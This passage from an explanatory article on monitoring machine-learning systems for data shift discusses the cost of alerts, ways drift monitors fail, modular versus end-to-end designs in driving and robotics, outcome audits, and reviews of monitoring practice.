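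The calculation assumes that staff investigate every alert, which may not be true. Suppose they have 13 hours a month for this work. Four monitors raise about 8.5 alerts a month, including those about harmful shifts, and these take 12.7 hours to investigate. A fifth monitor increases the total to 15.7 hours, so staff have to ignore about one alert in six. If they choose which alerts to ignore at random, they will miss about one harmful shift a year, while the new monitor finds one every ten years.

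Grouping related alerts lowers the cost. If the fifth monitor reacts to harmless shifts only when the others do, one investigation covers all the alerts and the fifth monitor costs $5,300. Naveed and colleagues list merging alerts that share a cause as an unsolved problem.

### How monitors fail

A monitor that has stopped running looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Shankar and Parameswaran describe a similar fault in a recommendation system, where the job that computed user features had not run successfully for weeks. The models kept reading the old values and did badly for new users, but nobody noticed until accuracy fell. Similarly, if the car's log stopped updating, a monitor could keep testing the same old trips.

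Operators can guard against this by displaying the time of the last new observation next to each monitor's score. They can also feed darkened trips to a copy of the monitor every month and check that it raises an alert.

Monitors can also miss a slow drift if their reference data is regularly updated. Suppose a monthly test compares the share of "near" readings with that of the month before, and a clouding lens lowers the share by 0.2 percentage points a month. Two batches of 400 trips typically differ by about two points by chance, so the test will hardly ever detect the change. After two years, the share has fallen from 10 to 5.2 per cent. By then, a test against the original reference data, with the three-point limit used earlier, would raise an alert in more than nine months out of ten. Keeping an old reference sample alongside the recent one makes sense, although comparisons with the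 old one will also trigger more alerts about harmless long-term changes.

A working monitor can still give false reassurance. In half of the scenarios that Pullu and colleagues tested, the shift changed only 0.29 to 0.57 per cent of the labels, and their best test missed every affected part. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead raised an alarm every time, and staff would soon learn to ignore such a monitor. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference sample and the new data, probably because of how the researchers had drawn the samples, and this difference was more than three times as large as the one caused by the real shift.

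Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a sample of cases the monitor did not flag as well as those it did. Checking only flagged cases can reveal false alarms but not what the monitor misses.

### Readable stages or one end-to-end model

Stage monitoring requires a system with separate stages, which designers may have good reasons to avoid. A fixed interface discards information. For example, the car's object list omits the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, so later stages can't use them. A model trained end to end can pass on whatever helps the final action. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that errors accumulate along a modular chain and that its stages may have different objectives. However, *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that errors are hard to trace without intermediate outputs.

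Recent evidence from robotics does not clearly favour either modular or end-to-end designs. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a modular robot arm system from ready-made vision models and a planner, and compared it with an end-to-end model trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. The modular system succeeded in 98 of 165 trials and the end-to-end model in 55. In the 75 trials that an outside team ran, the modular system succeeded in 42 and the end-to-end model in 27. The end-to-end model was slightly better at the simplest tasks, succeeding in 27 of 40 trials against the modular system's 22.

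On a larger simulated benchmark, the modular system succeeded 46.1 per cent of the time, more than any end-to-end model that had not been trained on data from the benchmark's simulators. An end-to-end model trained on such data succeeded 60.1 per cent of the time. End-to-end training may therefore work better when engineers have plenty of data from the conditions in which the system will be used. But fixed interfaces do not always reduce accuracy. In the eye clinic, the two-stage system and the single network had the same error rate.

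The benefit for diagnosis is clearer. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced each of the 55 failures to a module. Unstable or missed grasps caused 31, and wrong estimates of an object's shape caused 13. *NovaPlan* (2026), another robot system, assigns each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. Its 3D object tracking had the highest failure rate, at 20 per cent. Neither paper tests for shift, but repeating such counts every month would show which stage is getting worse.

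Some driving systems combine the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange hidden-layer results and train together end to end. The model also outputs readable objects and road elements, which other software uses for safety checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says many small modules become unmaintainable, but it also rejects a single model that turns pixels directly into steering commands. A separate system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo competes with companies that rely on end-to-end models. Neither post reports whether the readable outputs reduce accuracy.

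The planner may use hidden-layer results as well as the readable list of objects, and those results can change while the list stays normal. A monitor on the list alone would miss the shift, so the operator would then need a second monitor on the hidden layer.

### The case for watching only inputs and outcomes

Tests on individual features raise so many alarms that Shankar and Parameswaran argue for tracking overall accuracy first and examining the stages only after it falls. Where labels are missing, they would estimate accuracy.

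The car example also supports this approach. Labelling a random sample of 200 trips takes about three hours and can reveal errors that monitors on single stages miss. Under the assumptions above, monitoring only the images and the brake command and running this audit monthly would take about 15 hours a month, compared with 24 for the four monitors. The real saving may be smaller, because a monitor on the raw images would probably react to more harmless shifts.

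Monitoring the stages is still useful because an audit of final actions can miss rare errors. If wrong braking decisions rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a sample of 200 will contain about two, far below the limit of 12 used earlier. The audit also misses problems that later stages still compensate for, as in the 29 successful dockings before the robot failed.

Harm can also build up between audits. In the simulated taxiing experiment, several crashes occurred when repairs were made at fixed intervals, but none when repairs followed alerts. However, Hindy and colleagues tested only harmful shifts, so their comparison leaves out the work of investigating harmless ones.

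Finally, falling accuracy doesn't show which stage the errors begin in, and an operator who never stored the intermediate results can't check them later. Shankar and Parameswaran themselves recommend logging every component for this reason.

The amount of continuous monitoring should depend on how quickly a failure does harm. An online shop can usually wait until the next audit to correct poor recommendations, but a car's operator needs earlier warning. Either operator can store samples from every stage and let only a few monitors raise alerts. The remaining tests can run after an alert or a poor audit result, when staff are already investigating.

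### What reviews of practice found

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 94 studies and found that most monitoring research considers only a model's inputs, predictions and, where available, labels. In one of its examples, visits to a website by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older customers, a competitor's sale or a faulty data pipeline, and each calls for a different response. The drift alert doesn't show which cause is responsible, and the information needed to find out is often scattered across chat messages and personal notes.

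The review by Naveed and colleagues, from November 2026, also covers 94 sources, 57 from outside the academic literature, such as product websites. The monitoring they described focused on the model and its predictions. Only two sources covered monitoring for concept drift, which input monitors cannot detect. The most common difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources, was tracing a fault to the component where it began.

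The review distinguishes five layers: data preparation, the model, agent workflows, computing infrastructure and the application. No source covered all five, but only systems built on generative AI have an agent layer, so sources on other systems could cover at most four. Only eight sources covered four.

Evidence that the methods work was scarce. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live operation. Product websites account for much of the missing evaluation. Of the 24 academic sources in this group, 21 evaluated their method or tool, eight of them in live operation. The evidence was weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites.

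The evaluations mostly measured how well and how fast a monitor detected problems. Few measured its effect on staff or business results, so an operator setting an alert budget will have to record how long investigations take and how many find a harmful shift.
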